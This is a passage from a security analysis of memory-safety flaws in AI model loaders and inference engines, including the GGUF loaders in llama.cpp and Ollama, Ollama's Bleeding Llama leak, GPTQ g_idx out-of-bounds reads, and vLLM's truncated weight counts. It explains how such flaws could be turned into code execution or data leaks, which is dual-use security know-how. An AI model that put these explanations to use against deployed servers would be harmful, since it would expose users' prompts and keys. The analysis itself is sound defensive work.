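The post's technical case is weak, including for the one claim rated critical, which concerns the alignment setting. The loader rounds file positions up to a multiple of this setting and accepts any power of two. According to the post, a huge value would send the loader far past the end of the file and cause out-of-bounds memory reads. But a file position is not a memory address, and a program that reads past the end of a file normally just gets no data. The post's test file also gives the wrong length for the setting's name, so the loader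 would not recognise the setting. An upper limit on the alignment would still be sensible, particularly for 32-bit machines, where the rounding could wrap around more easily.

Two other claims, both rated high, concern running out of memory. The first is that the loader allows strings of up to 1 GiB. However, it also rejects any string longer than the rest of the file, so an attacker would need a very large file to exploit this. The second is that the Python reader doesn't limit the number of dimensions. That looks like a real omission, but the post claims only that it could exhaust memory.

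The remaining three claims are more speculative. One involves unknown type codes, but according to the post, a later step rejects most of them. Another is a possible division by zero, but the loader already tests for zero there, also according to the post. The last concerns comparisons between signed and unsigned numbers, and the post does not include a file that triggers a problem.

### From a crash to running code

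Archibald and Talos both warned that a malicious file could run code on the victim's computer, but their published demonstrations end in crashes. In Archibald's test, the heap's consistency check detected the damage and the program stopped. Talos used AddressSanitizer, a testing tool that halts a program at its first bad memory access. Its logs prove that the overflows occurred, but readers can't tell from them what would have happened next in an ordinary build.

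To take over a program, an attacker needs the overflow to overwrite a stored address that the program will later jump to, and the program has to keep running until that jump. Overwriting the wrong value before reaching that address can crash the program immediately, and the heap layout varies between operating systems, versions and builds.

Modern systems also normally mark memory that holds data as non-executable, so the processor won't run machine code that an attacker has placed in a string or a tensor. The attacker has to reuse code already in the program instead. Address randomisation makes that harder by loading the code at a different location each time the program starts.

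An out-of-bounds read can remove that last protection by revealing an address. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes such a flaw in llama.cpp, which could write memory addresses into the server's logs. The attacker needed write access to the folder where the server saves its state, so a GGUF file alone was not enough. The leak has a moderate severity score of 6.3 on its own, but it could make a takeover much more practical when combined with a heap overflow.

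Reliably taking over a machine is harder with a malicious GGUF file than with requests to a server, because the attacker has to decide on the file's contents in advance and usually gets one attempt per victim. Someone attacking a server can use one request to learn a memory address and another to exploit it. However, a popular file could have thousands of victims, and the attacker may need only a few successes.

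Tokarev and Itach give some idea of the effort needed to exploit memory errors, although the two flaws they pursued furthest were use-after-free errors in software around the model, not errors in reading GGUF. On Android, they ran code with the app's permissions. On llama.cpp's server, they gained control of an address the program read from, but only in about one of every hundred attempts. They stopped there and said that a full takeover would still require a way around address randomisation. On macOS, the same approach was much harder because of how the system manages freed memory.

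Severity scores reflect these differences poorly. MLX's developers rated their GGUF crash as low, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-62609* (2025) gives it 5.3 and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-139* (2025) gives it 7.5. CVE-2026-27940 gives an attacker a more direct way to overwrite memory than CVE-2025-53630, yet it scored 7.8 and the older flaw scored 8.9. The newer flaw scored lower because its assessors assumed a local attack in which the user has to open the file, whereas the 8.9 is based on a network attack requiring no user action. The 7.8 also comes from an older version of the scoring system.

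Some scores do not match the type of flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) covers a reachable assertion in llama.cpp builds up to b5693, where a file can trigger a check that deliberately stops the program. Its score of 7.5 is based entirely on a loss of confidential data and includes no loss of availability.

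## Does writing the loader in a memory-safe language solve the problem?

Writing the loader in a memory-safe language only partly solves the problem. Ollama's developers wrote most of it in Go, a memory-safe language, and kept C and C++ for the heavy arithmetic. Go's checks would have turned most of the overwrites in llama.cpp's loader into crashes, but a Go program can switch those checks off. Ollama's best-known flaw, Bleeding Llama, was in a Go function that switched them off, and it let strangers read other people's prompts from a server's memory.

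### What Go checks, and where the checks stop

A Go program normally accesses a block of memory through a slice, which stores the block's address and length. Go checks each index into the slice against that length and interrupts the program with an error called a panic if the index is too large. Go also frees memory only once nothing in the program refers to it, so ordinary Go code can't cause a use-after-free.

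Go does not check integer arithmetic for overflow, so sums can still wrap around and a huge length can still turn negative, as one did in llama.cpp's vocabulary flaw (CVE-2025-49847). *GGUF readString() Integer Overflow*, an individual's report on Hugging Face, describes the same mistake in Ollama's Go parser, where Go's allocation function rejects the negative length and panics. The report's test looks doubtful because it sends the GGUF file directly to an address that expects a JSON request. But the report correctly describes how Go treats a negative length, and a panic is much better than an overwrite.

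Go's bounds checks depend on the recorded length of each slice being correct. Go's `unsafe` package lets a programmer build a slice at any memory address with any length. Go still checks each index against that length, but the check is worthless if the length came from an untrusted file. Calling a C function creates a similar problem, because the function receives an address and usually a separate count, and C does not check that the count matches the memory at that address.

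### Bleeding Llama

Ollama can quantize a model while importing it. A user uploads a GGUF file and asks the server to create a model from it in a different number format. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that the server first converts each tensor to 32-bit numbers and then to the requested format, so Ollama doesn't need a separate conversion for every pair of formats. The server then saves the result as a new model file.

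The server takes the number of weights in each tensor from the dimensions that the file declares. In the source code of Ollama 0.9.0, the function calculates the tensor's size in bytes and tries to read that much from the file. If the file ends early, Go's reading function returns whatever it found and reports no error. The code doesn't check whether any bytes are missing before it converts the declared number of weights.

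Suppose the table declares 1,000 weights of 4 bytes each, but the file holds only 100. The program correctly creates a 400-byte slice. It then uses `unsafe` to build a second slice at the same address with a length of 1,000 weights, or 4,000 bytes. The last 3,600 bytes are outside the original slice. Without `unsafe`, Go would have panicked when the program tried to read the 101st weight. For weights in other formats, the program passes the same declared count to C code, which also reads past the end of the data.

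The server converts the extra bytes as if they were weights and saves them in the new model. Ollama can also upload a model to a registry, a server that stores models for others to download, and the requester could choose which registry. An attacker could therefore make a vulnerable server send out part of its memory inside a model file. Cyera recovered the stolen text in readable form, even though quantization usually discards precision and might have garbled it.

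In Cyera's demonstration, three people were chatting with a model on the server during the attack. The stolen memory contained users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), and environment variables, which are settings where operators often keep passwords and API keys. When engineers connect a coding tool such as Claude Code to Ollama, the tool's output also passes through the server, so source code could leak. Ollama runs each model in a separate process, but this did not help, because the faulty conversion ran in the main server that handles everyone's requests.

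Cyera's claim that the flaw exposes the server's entire memory seems too strong. A single read covers only the memory that follows the buffer, and a read that runs too far would normally reach an address the process can't access and crash it. Still, even a small part of a busy server's memory can contain a valid API key.

The attack required no login because Ollama, as distributed, has no authentication on the functions that create and upload models. Partly for this reason, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of 9.1. An attacker still had to be able to reach the server. Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from all networks by default, but GCVE gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. A startup log in Gerste's conference talk *Lethal Language Models* (2025) shows the same address. A standard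 installation was therefore probably not open to the internet until someone changed that setting, although Cyera estimates around 300,000 servers were exposed.

Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw with two comparisons. The loader rejects a tensor if its declared position and size mean it would extend past the end of the file, and the quantizer checks the length of the data again before the `unsafe` read.

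### When the flaw became public

The fix was visible more than two months before users had a clear reason to install it. Ollama's commit log dates it to late on 24 February 2026 in the developer's time zone, which was 25 February in UTC, the date Cyera and GCVE give. The commit is titled "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", and its description does not mention security.

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February. According to its timeline, Ollama confirmed it on 25 February and asked Cyera to obtain the CVE number. The next day Cyera warned that users would not know to install the fix quickly if Ollama released it without marking it as a security patch. On 2 March Cyera applied for a number from MITRE, which runs the CVE list, and was still waiting on 26 April. It then asked Echo, another body that can issue CVE numbers, which assigned one within two days.

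The sources give disclosure dates ranging from 1 to 5 May. Cyera's timeline dates the CVE record to 1 May and Cyera's technical report to 2 May, but the record's own publication date is 4 May, and the advisory on Cyera's website is dated 5 May. The timeline also has an entry for 29 February 2026, a day that did not exist, so its dates are not entirely reliable. The safest date for formal disclosure is 4 May, though the technical report may have been online two days earlier.

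By then a nearly identical flaw was public. On 22 April, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), which described an out-of-bounds read in the same part of Ollama and named the `unsafe` function responsible. Jeremy Brown had found the flaw with the help of AI. CERT/CC had notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did, but got no answer, and it reported that no patch was available.

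That was probably wrong, since version 0.17.1 had added the check that CERT/CC recommends. But CERT/CC's flaw has its own number, CVE-2026-5757, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5757* also lists it separately. None of these records lists the February fix as covering both flaws. CERT/CC also warns that an attacker could write to the server's memory, but its explanation, like Cyera's, covers only reading it.

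### From a bad layer number to running code

Paul Gerste, a researcher at the security company Sonar, began looking at Ollama for Pwn2Own Berlin 2025, a contest that pays for working attacks on popular software. Ollama was one of six targets in the contest's new AI category. Gerste's talk describes three bugs in how Ollama's C and C++ code handled GGUF metadata.

In one bug, the code copied text from the file into a 32-byte buffer without checking the text's length. Sonar's code scanner had flagged it, but Gerste saw no dangerous use for the overwritten memory. Another bug was in a function that fetches a string from an array. It checked that the metadata entry was an array but not that the array contained strings, so it could treat other data as a string's address.

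He pursued the third bug, an out-of-bounds write in the code for mllama, a version of Llama that also accepts images. An mllama file gives the number of layers and a list of the layers that need special treatment. The program made a table with one entry per layer and marked the listed layers in it, but did not check that the listed numbers were within the table. If a file with 40 layers listed layer 5,000, the program would write to memory far outside the table.

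Each of these writes could only change a single bit from 0 to 1. Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution* showed that a malicious model could still use them to run arbitrary code. The attacker needed access to Ollama's API to load the model.

Gerste did not manage this on an official release. Those releases use address randomisation for the program's own code, and Ollama starts a new process for each model and reads the file almost immediately, so an attacker has practically no opportunity to learn an address first. He put the contest aside for this reason. He later succeeded with a copy of Ollama compiled without that protection, which Go's build command omits by default. He thinks an attack on the official releases is also possible, but he hasn't demonstrated one.

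The flaw affects versions before 0.7.0. When Gerste went to report it on 15 May 2025, he could not find the vulnerable file in the latest code because Ollama's developers had replaced the C++ code for mllama with Go code two days earlier. If the Go version lacked the same check, a layer number outside the table would cause a panic instead of changing other memory. The rewrite removed an exploitable flaw before anyone had reported it, which is about the best evidence there is for memory-safe languages in this area.

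The same move to Go probably introduced Bleeding Llama. According to Ollama's commit log, the developers moved the quantization logic into Go on 6 May 2025, a week before version 0.7.0, and left the conversion to GGML, the C and C++ arithmetic library underneath llama.cpp. The log for that part of the code starts with this change. GCVE lists all versions before 0.17.1 as affected, so the older code may have had a similar flaw, but the `unsafe` read in version 0.9.0 is in the newer Go code. Programmers who want speed have good reasons to use `unsafe` there, because it avoids copying a large array.

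### Flaws on both sides of the boundary

FuzzingLabs, a security company in Paris, also prepared an attack on Ollama for Pwn2Own. *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, a talk by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz at Black Hat Europe 2025, describes a heap overflow that the team found by fuzzing four weeks before the contest. Ollama's Go code accepted a metadata field of any length and passed it to the C++ code, which copied it into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. A length check in either the Go or the C++ code would have prevented the overflow.

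Two weeks before the contest, Ollama's developers removed the bug during a large reorganisation of the code, without announcing a security fix. FuzzingLabs says its attack was almost working by then. Judging by the description, this could be the text-copying bug that Gerste had set aside. If so, the two teams judged it very differently, because FuzzingLabs saw a clear route to running code. Neither team published a finished attack based on it, so whether it can be used to run code remains an open question. Nobody entered the contest with an attack on Ollama, but that reflects the timing of Ollama's code changes more than its security.

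FuzzingLabs had also been auditing Ollama before the contest. Between October 2024 and February 2025 it found seven flaws, including crashes, memory exhaustion, token theft and memory errors. It reported them through Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Several reports went months without a first review, and some fixes were incomplete or unannounced.

The talk gives details of two of the seven. In CVE-2024-12886, Ollama read a registry's entire response into memory without a limit, so a small compressed response from a malicious registry could expand until memory ran out. In CVE-2025-51471, a registry could redirect Ollama to another server, and Ollama would send the user's access token there. Whoever ran that server could then use the token to get into private registries.

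FuzzingLabs reported the token flaw in December 2024, and nobody reviewed the report. Another company's AI code scanner later produced the same demonstration, and that company's proposed fix received the CVE number. When reports wait this long, a flaw can remain open for months whatever language the code is written in.

Neither of these flaws breaks memory safety. Go, Rust and Python all allow a program to read a large response or send a token to the wrong server. FuzzingLabs doesn't say how many of the other five flaws were memory errors, so we can't tell from these seven what share of Ollama's flaws a stricter use of Go would have prevented.

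### Loaders in Python and Rust

Python checks memory accesses as Go does, so malformed files mostly waste a Python loader's time and memory. *gguf Python Library Validation Bypass*, another individual's report on Hugging Face, examines version 0.19.0 of the Python library for reading GGUF files. The library sets no upper limit on the declared number of tensors or metadata entries, so a malicious file can keep the processor busy and use up memory. The report rates the severity of this flaw 5.5 out of 10. The same kind of unchecked count led to heap overflows in llama.cpp's loader.

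Ollama's Go code has had similar trouble with memory use. According to *ollama qwen3next converter unbounded allocation PoC (source-verified)*, a report from July 2026, a file of a few bytes can make one of Ollama's model converters reserve a large buffer before checking any of the file's contents. Someone else had already reported the same pattern in Ollama's safetensors reader and proposed a fix, which the developers had not yet merged. These are claims by individuals and deserve less weight than a developer's advisory. They describe only a crash or a stalled program, which is a nuisance on a laptop but can cause an outage if the server is shared.

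There is little public evidence about GGUF loaders written in Rust. A Rust program that runs GGUF models may call llama.cpp instead of using a Rust loader. For example, llama-crab's low-level package gives Rust programs access to llama.cpp's functions. Its documentation describes the package as "unsafe by design" and recommends a safer companion package for most programmers. A safer package of this kind can stop a Rust programmer from misusing llama.cpp, but it can't add a missing size check inside llama.cpp's loader.

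A loader in Go or Rust that used neither `unsafe` code nor C would have reduced Bleeding Llama and Gerste's flaw to crashes. Few engines can avoid both, since they need native code to run models quickly. But a safe language still leaves much less code to examine. In C++, any line that uses an address might be wrong, while in Go a reviewer looking for memory errors can start by searching for `unsafe` and for calls into C. Cyera says that Bleeding Llama was in the only place where Ollama used `unsafe`. Code that Gerste quotes from an earlier version shows at least one other use, to release text that Go had passed to C, so there may be more places to check than Cyera's statement suggests. At each one, the reviewer has to find out where the length came from and whether anything compared it with the real size of the data.

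### Ollama's return to llama.cpp

Ollama has since moved some of this work back to C and C++. It had previously built its own engine on GGML, but PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (2026) quotes the developers' plan to support llama.cpp directly. The change arrived with version 0.30. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) lists the reasons as wider model and hardware support and speeds up to 20% higher on Nvidia hardware, and does not include security.

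Ollama's users therefore depend again on fixes to llama.cpp, and on how soon Ollama adopts them. The November release notes collected in Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) show frequent updates. Version 0.40.17 moved to llama.cpp build b12257, much newer than b8146, the build that completed the GGUF loader fixes of 2025 and early 2026. Someone still running an Ollama release from that summer has the llama.cpp build that came with it, and updating llama.cpp separately does not change the copy inside Ollama.

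## What can go wrong in the GPU code that runs GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF models?

A model file can pass every check its loader makes and still cause a memory error when a GPU kernel uses the numbers in it. Researchers have found such flaws in kernels for GPTQ and GGUF models. The publicly documented flaws make a kernel read outside an array or leave part of one unfilled. Nobody has publicly shown that these flaws let an attacker take over a computer. The most serious claimed effect, a leak of one user's data into another user's session, has been argued for but not demonstrated.

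Most GPTQ and AWQ weights come in safetensors files, whose header gives each array's number type, shape and position in the file. A loader can use these to confirm that an array of 4 × 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 32,768 bytes and lies inside the file. But the header cannot record that the numbers in one array are row numbers in another. GPTQ's g_idx, for example, is stored as a plain list of integers, and only the GPTQ code can check whether they are valid row numbers.

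In *AI Security at Scale*, a talk at the CanSecWest 2026 security conference, Nathan Keys describes this gap in several programs, including vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang, another engine for serving models to many users. He names three recurring patterns.

| Keys's term | Meaning | Example in a quantized model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extent disagreement | Two pieces of code use different sizes for the same data | One allocates room for four billion weights and the other processes none of them |
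| Cardinality mismatch | Two arrays that should have matching numbers of entries do not | A layer has 32 groups but only 20 rows of scales |
| Invalid index domain | A number used as a position lies outside the array | A layer has groups 0 to 3 and an input is assigned to group 900 |

Keys also separates four levels of evidence: finding a suspicious line of source code, showing that a model file can get past the loader and reach that line, showing that the compiled code really accesses the wrong memory, and demonstrating harm as a result. Reports about GPU code often describe harm when their evidence reaches only one of the earlier levels.

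### A group number that points past the scales

A GPTQ layer with 512 inputs and 4,096 outputs, quantized in groups of 128, has four groups, numbered 0 to 3. Its scales array has four rows of 4,096 numbers. Its g_idx array has one entry for each of the 512 inputs, and every entry should be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

A GPU kernel runs in thousands of threads at once, and each thread calculates the memory addresses it needs. To restore the weight that connects input i to output j, a thread looks up g = g_idx[i] and then fetches the scale from

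address = start of scales + (g × 4,096 + j) × 2

The 2 is the size of each scale in bytes. If g is 3, the address falls in the last row. If the file has 900 there instead, the address is about 7 MiB further on, far past the end of the scales array. The thread uses the same group number to look up the zero point, so that read is out of bounds too. A negative entry would produce an address before the start of the array.

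A safetensors loader would not detect the bad g_idx entry, because 900 is a valid 32-bit integer and the array has the right length. *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026), a study of how local engines load models, points out that scanners on model-sharing sites mainly look for malicious behaviour and unsafe ways of saving objects, and do little checking of a file's structural fields. The study concerns GGUF loading, but these scanners are unlikely to catch a bad g_idx entry for the same reason.

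### What a GPU does with a bad address

A GPU has memory protection, much like a CPU. If a thread reads an address that the program never reserved, the GPU stops the kernel and reports an error. On Nvidia cards, the program usually has to restart before it can use the GPU again, so on a shared server everyone's session ends.

Often, though, the address belongs to the program. PyTorch requests memory from the GPU driver in large blocks and divides them among arrays itself, because going back to the driver each time would be slow. An address 7 MiB past a small array may well hold another layer's weights or data from someone's unfinished calculation. The GPU then doesn't stop the thread, which uses whatever value is there as a scale.

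One bad entry is enough to spoil a layer, because every output adds up contributions from all 512 inputs. If input 40 has nonsense scales, all 4,096 outputs are wrong whenever that input isn't zero. A nonsense scale can also be infinity or "not a number", which about one in every 32 possible 16-bit patterns represents in the format that these scales usually use. Once such a value gets into a sum, it tends to spread through the rest of the network, and the model produces garbage.

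Stealing data through these flaws is harder than in Bleeding Llama, where Ollama saved stray memory into a file that the attacker could collect. Here the stray bytes are multiplied by other numbers, summed and passed through the remaining layers before anyone sees a result. Someone who knew all the weights might be able to work backwards to part of the original data, but none of the public records of these flaws includes a demonstration of that.

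A write outside an array would be more serious than a read, since it could change another layer's weights or another user's answer. An attacker would still find it harder to reach the rest of the computer this way than through a heap overflow in llama.cpp's loader. GPU memory mostly holds numbers, while the addresses that the main program jumps to are in main memory, which a GPU kernel normally can't access unless the program has shared it. The driver also stops programs from accessing each other's GPU memory, but that doesn't help much on a server like vLLM, where one program handles every user's data.

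### The GPTQModel flaw

GPTQModel is a program from the company ModelCloud that quantizes and runs models. OSV's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) describes how a g_idx array from a checkpoint can trigger an out-of-bounds read in the program's dequantization kernel. The record was published on 7 September 2026, and version 7.3.0 fixes the flaw. The description covers GPTQModel "up to 7.2.0", but the list of affected versions begins at 7.0, so it is unclear whether releases before 7.0 have the flaw. For anyone still using one of those releases, it is safer to assume that it does.

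The faulty kernel is in `tritonv2.py`. It is written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that looks like Python and is stored in Python files but doesn't have Python's checks on memory access. The programmer adds an offset to an array's address and loads what is there, much as in C. Someone who looked for memory errors only in GPTQModel's C++ code would therefore miss this one.

Triton offers a partial safeguard called a mask, a condition that turns off individual reads. Programmers mostly use masks at the edges of a matrix, where some threads have no weight to work on. A mask that stops a thread from reading past the end of g_idx doesn't check the values stored in g_idx. The kernel needs a second condition to check those values, or the program has to check the whole array before starting the kernel.

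Keys presents a GPTQModel case that is almost certainly this one. He traces values from a checkpoint, through the launch code that GPTQModel uses in production, to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU. That meets his third level of evidence, which is stronger than a warning based on reading source code. He doesn't report stolen data or a takeover in his summary of the case.

The same checkpoint may behave differently in vLLM, which has several kernels for GPTQ models. Some receive a sorting order instead of g_idx, so the 900 never reaches them, while others receive the sorted group numbers, including the 900. A GPTQModel user would therefore learn very little from testing a suspicious checkpoint in vLLM.

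ModelCloud has since added more checks to GPT-QModel (the project's current spelling). The version 7.11.0 release notes list "stronger checkpoint validation" under security, but the entry doesn't specify which relations between arrays the program now checks.

### One flaw, three severity scores

Three public databases rate the GPTQModel flaw, and their scores run from low to high.

| Database | Score | Scoring system | Does the score reflect that the victim has to load the file? | Does it reflect that no attacks are known? |
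| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSV | 2.1 (low) | CVSS 4.0 | Yes | Yes |
| OffSeq | 5.3 (medium) | CVSS 4.0 | Yes | Apparently not |
| CERT.hr | 7.5 | CVSS 2 | No | No |

The first two scores come from the same ratings. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) gives exactly the same string of codes as OSV, including a final code meaning that a proof of concept is public but nobody has reported an attack. This code lowers the score, because CVSS 4.0 scores a flaw as if attackers were already using it unless the assessor records otherwise. OffSeq seems to show the figure from before the reduction. A reader who sees "public exploit available" next to 2.1 could easily think that one of them is a mistake.

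The highest score comes from *CVE-2026-86288* (2026), by CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer security team. It uses the older version 2 of the scoring system, which has no separate entry for an action by the victim. An assessor can account for such an action by rating the attack as more complex, but this assessment rates the complexity as low. The flaw is therefore scored as if an attacker could trigger it at will over the network, although somebody first has to download the checkpoint and run it in GPTQModel.

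All three databases also count a small loss of integrity and availability. That is defensible even though the flaw only reads memory, because bad scales change the model's answers and a bad address can stop the server. The medium score is probably the fairest of the three for someone who runs checkpoints from strangers. As of early December 2026, OffSeq had no reports of attackers using the flaw.

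### The same lookup in ONNX Runtime

Like GPTQModel, ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for models in the ONNX format, used g_idx without checking it. Its MatMulNBits operation multiplies by low-bit weights and accepts a g_idx array. According to ONNX Runtime's *Validate g_idx values in MatMulNBits to prevent OOB read*, both the GPU and CPU code for 4-bit weights used the g_idx values directly as positions in the scales and zero points. On a CPU, the out-of-bounds read would be in the program's main memory, where passwords and keys are more likely to be than in GPU memory. The developers added a range check and tests.

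That change didn't cover ONNX Runtime's separate code for 8-bit weights, which contained the same lookup on Nvidia GPUs. The developers fixed this later in *Validate MatMulNBits 8-bit g_idx bounds on CUDA*. Similarly, in llama.cpp, the fix for one overflow missed the next calculation in the same function. Kernels are especially prone to incomplete fixes because programmers write a separate version for each bit width and each kind of hardware, and the versions tend to share mistakes.

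With the 8-bit fix, the program checks that every g_idx entry is at least 0 and less than the number of groups before it starts the kernel, and returns an error if one isn't. The kernel also clamps each entry to that range, so 900 would become 3 in a layer with four groups. Two new tests confirm that the operation fails when an entry is negative or too large.

The first check is more useful to the person running the model. The second prevents the bad read by forcing 900 to 3, but the kernel then restores the weights with the wrong group's scale, and the model gives wrong answers with no explanation. The second check is still worth having in case other code starts the kernel without running the first.

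The first check takes too little time to justify leaving it out. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights but only 4,096 entries in g_idx, and a program that doesn't change g_idx after loading needs to check those entries only once.

### A count that wraps to zero in vLLM

vLLM can also run GGUF models, using GPU kernels adapted from llama.cpp. In June 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw in these kernels, CVE-2026-53923, which matches Keys's first pattern. Part of the code kept the number of weights as a 64-bit integer, and another part kept it as a 32-bit integer.

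OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) gives the example of a tensor with 65,536 × 65,536 weights, or 4,294,967,296 (2³²) in total. In binary, that number is a 1 followed by 32 zeros. A 32-bit integer keeps only the last 32 digits, so the count becomes 0.

The program allocates the output before this happens, with the correct dimensions, which take up 8 GiB at 16 bits per weight. It then passes the count to the dequantization kernel as the number of weights to process. Because the count is 0, the kernel processes no weights and leaves the 8 GiB unchanged.

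The kernel would fill other large tensors only partly. If the count were an unsigned 16-bit integer, a tensor of 66,000 weights would get a count of 66,000 − 65,536 = 464. The kernel would restore the first 464 weights and leave the other 65,536 places unchanged.

Those places hold whatever was in memory before, because vLLM creates the output with PyTorch's `empty` function, which reserves memory without clearing it. Programmers often use `empty` to save the time of clearing memory, which is safe only if the kernel then overwrites all of it. A related function in the same file uses `zeros`, which clears the memory first, so it can't expose old data this way.

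An attacker could not make this file very small, because 2³² weights take up 2.25 GiB in Q4_0, but that is an ordinary size for a GGUF download. A model made without malicious intent could also exceed the limit. A vocabulary of 262,144 entries with 8,192 weights each has 2,147,483,648 weights, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

The advisory names four affected functions, but the case for the last three looks weaker than for the first. The first function multiplies two dimensions, so the product can exceed two billion even when each dimension is fairly modest. The others convert a single dimension, the number of columns in the layer's input, which would have to exceed two billion by itself. At 16 bits per number, the input for a single token would then take more than 4 GiB.

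The advisory also attributes all the problems to one cause, the 32-bit count in a type definition that all the dequantization kernels share, and recommends widening it to 64 bits. This would fix the first function but would not by itself change the other three, since the advisory places their conversions on separate lines of code.

OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) lists versions from 0.5.5 as affected and the test release 0.23.1rc0 as the first with the fix. Users of GGUF models therefore need a version newer than 0.23.0.

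### Old memory and other people's data

That record's title calls the flaw a "GPU buffer overflow", but its description is of a kernel that writes less than it should into a large enough block. NVD's *CVE-2026-53923 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, classifies the flaw as a faulty conversion between number types that exposes sensitive information, which fits the description better.

The code quoted in the advisory shows the fault. The count is 64 bits wide on one side of a function call and 32 bits on the other, and the output starts out uncleared. The advisory's claim that its example produces no error or warning is doubtful, because Nvidia's software normally treats an attempt to start a kernel with no work as an error. A program that checks for errors would detect this, though a partly filled output would be harder to detect.

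The leak between users is much less certain. The GPU memory that vLLM reuses may still contain numbers from another user's request. The advisory argues that these numbers end up in the unfilled part of the output, and then in the next user's calculation. This is plausible because engines often dequantize weights repeatedly while answering requests, so the output could occupy recently used memory each time.

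To learn anything, though, an attacker needs the leftover memory to contain private data and has to recover that data from the model's output. vLLM reserves the memory for stored conversations when it starts and keeps it between requests, so the reused memory mostly holds intermediate results, which are lists of numbers from which text may or may not be recoverable. The program then treats these numbers as weights and multiplies them by the next user's input, and the attacker sees only the final text. The advisory doesn't demonstrate any of these steps.

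The attacker also needs the operator to keep the model running. If most of one weight matrix were leftover memory, the model would probably write nonsense, and few operators would keep serving it to customers. Loading such a file would most likely result in a broken model, with a slim chance of a leak.

Assessors disagree about how much weight to give that chance. GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored the flaw 5.3. Red Hat's *Bug 2491579 (CVE-2026-53923)* (2026) rates it low, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923* gives it a base score of 7.5. Red Hat's rating seems closest to what anyone has shown. An operator who loads customer-chosen models on a GPU shared with other customers has more reason to worry than Red Hat's average user.

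vLLM may contain more conversions of this kind. *I Found 221 Bugs in vLLM*, a researcher's account of auditing its C++ and GPU code, counts 221 places where a 64-bit tensor dimension is converted to a 32-bit number before being used to allocate GPU memory. The researcher argues that a GGUF file could trigger a true overflow through some of them, and adds that vLLM closed the report. An overflow would occur if the program allocated memory from a wrapped number and a kernel then wrote the full amount, which would be a worse flaw than CVE-2026-53923.

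However, a count of suspicious lines is only the first of Keys's levels. Many of those dimensions may never get near two billion, or may come from vLLM's own settings instead of the file. The 221 places are better read as lines to check than as separate flaws, but they do suggest that widening one type definition did not fix the whole problem.

### AWQ's simpler layout

No public CVE seems to cover an AWQ-specific memory error in vLLM or in AutoAWQ, an older program for making and running AWQ models. The AWQ fixes in GPT-QModel's release notes concern accuracy, memory use and compatibility. SGLang's status is less clear because Keys examined it but doesn't connect it with AWQ.

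The layout is probably part of the reason. An AWQ checkpoint has no g_idx, so a file can't assign an input to group 900. vLLM's Triton kernel for AWQ calculates the group from the row number instead. With groups of 128, row 300 is in group 2 (300 / 128, rounded down). The kernel also compares the result with the number of groups and uses zero for any scale outside that range. It only subtracts from the stored weights and multiplies them, and it never uses a value from the checkpoint's three arrays as an address.

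The shapes of the arrays still matter because the kernel uses them to calculate addresses. vLLM finds the group size by dividing a layer's number of inputs by the number of rows in the scales array, and requires the group size to be 32, 64, 128 or the whole input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, a scales array with 20 rows would give 204, and the program would stop. It would also stop if the zero points and scales had different numbers of rows. These checks deal with Keys's second pattern, mismatched counts.

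vLLM's size checks for AWQ weights are not quite complete. One function multiplies by the weights directly, and another, used for larger batches, restores the whole matrix first. The first checks that the scales have as many columns as the unpacked weights. The second compares the scales only with the zero points, so if both were too narrow, the check would still pass and the kernel would read past the end of each row.

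In normal use a checkpoint probably can't cause this. vLLM's AWQ loader allocates the arrays with shapes calculated from the model's configuration before filling them from the checkpoint, so the widths come from the same number and agree. In Keys's terms, this is a suspicious line of code that the loader keeps out of reach. It could become a real flaw if someone reused the function in a program whose loader doesn't ensure that the widths match.

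vLLM writes these checks as Python `assert` statements, which is also a weakness because Python skips them in optimized mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a serious flaw that this caused elsewhere in vLLM. An `assert` was supposed to restrict what a model could load, but in optimized mode Python skipped it, and a malicious model could run code on the server. Ordinary `if` statements that raise an error would work in either mode.

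AWQ's layout doesn't prevent integer overflow either. The kernel still multiplies row numbers by row lengths to get addresses, and any AWQ code that kept those products in 32 bits could overflow on a very large matrix, much as vLLM's GGUF code did. AWQ models can also be exposed to bugs in GPTQ code. Once vLLM has rearranged an AWQ checkpoint into its GPTQ-like form, the same kernels can run both kinds of model, so a mistake in how a shared kernel handles shapes could affect both.

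Extreme values in the file can make a model's answers wrong without causing any memory access outside the arrays. This happened in one of GPT-QModel's AWQ paths, which used to restore the weights in a number format with too narrow a range, so a very large scale became infinity and a very small one became zero. GPT-QModel now checks the scales before choosing the format.

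## Which flaws lie in the inference engine rather than in the file?

An inference engine can be unsafe even when the model file is sound. The engine also takes numbers from web requests and from other machines, and it runs several threads, or streams of work, that share memory. The native code that handles these inputs and threads can contain the same kinds of memory errors as a GGUF loader.

Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) describes CVE-2026-21869, a flaw in llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp. When a conversation outgrows its space, the server can drop some old tokens (the short pieces of text that a model works with) and move the later ones down to fill the gap. A web request can specify how many tokens to drop, and the server did not reject negative numbers. Dropping 50 tokens moves the token at position 100 down to position 50. A value of −50 would move it up to position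 150, and tokens near the end of the list would be written to memory outside it. An attacker needs only to send such a request, whereas Bleeding Llama also required a malicious GGUF file.

### Cyera's ten flaws

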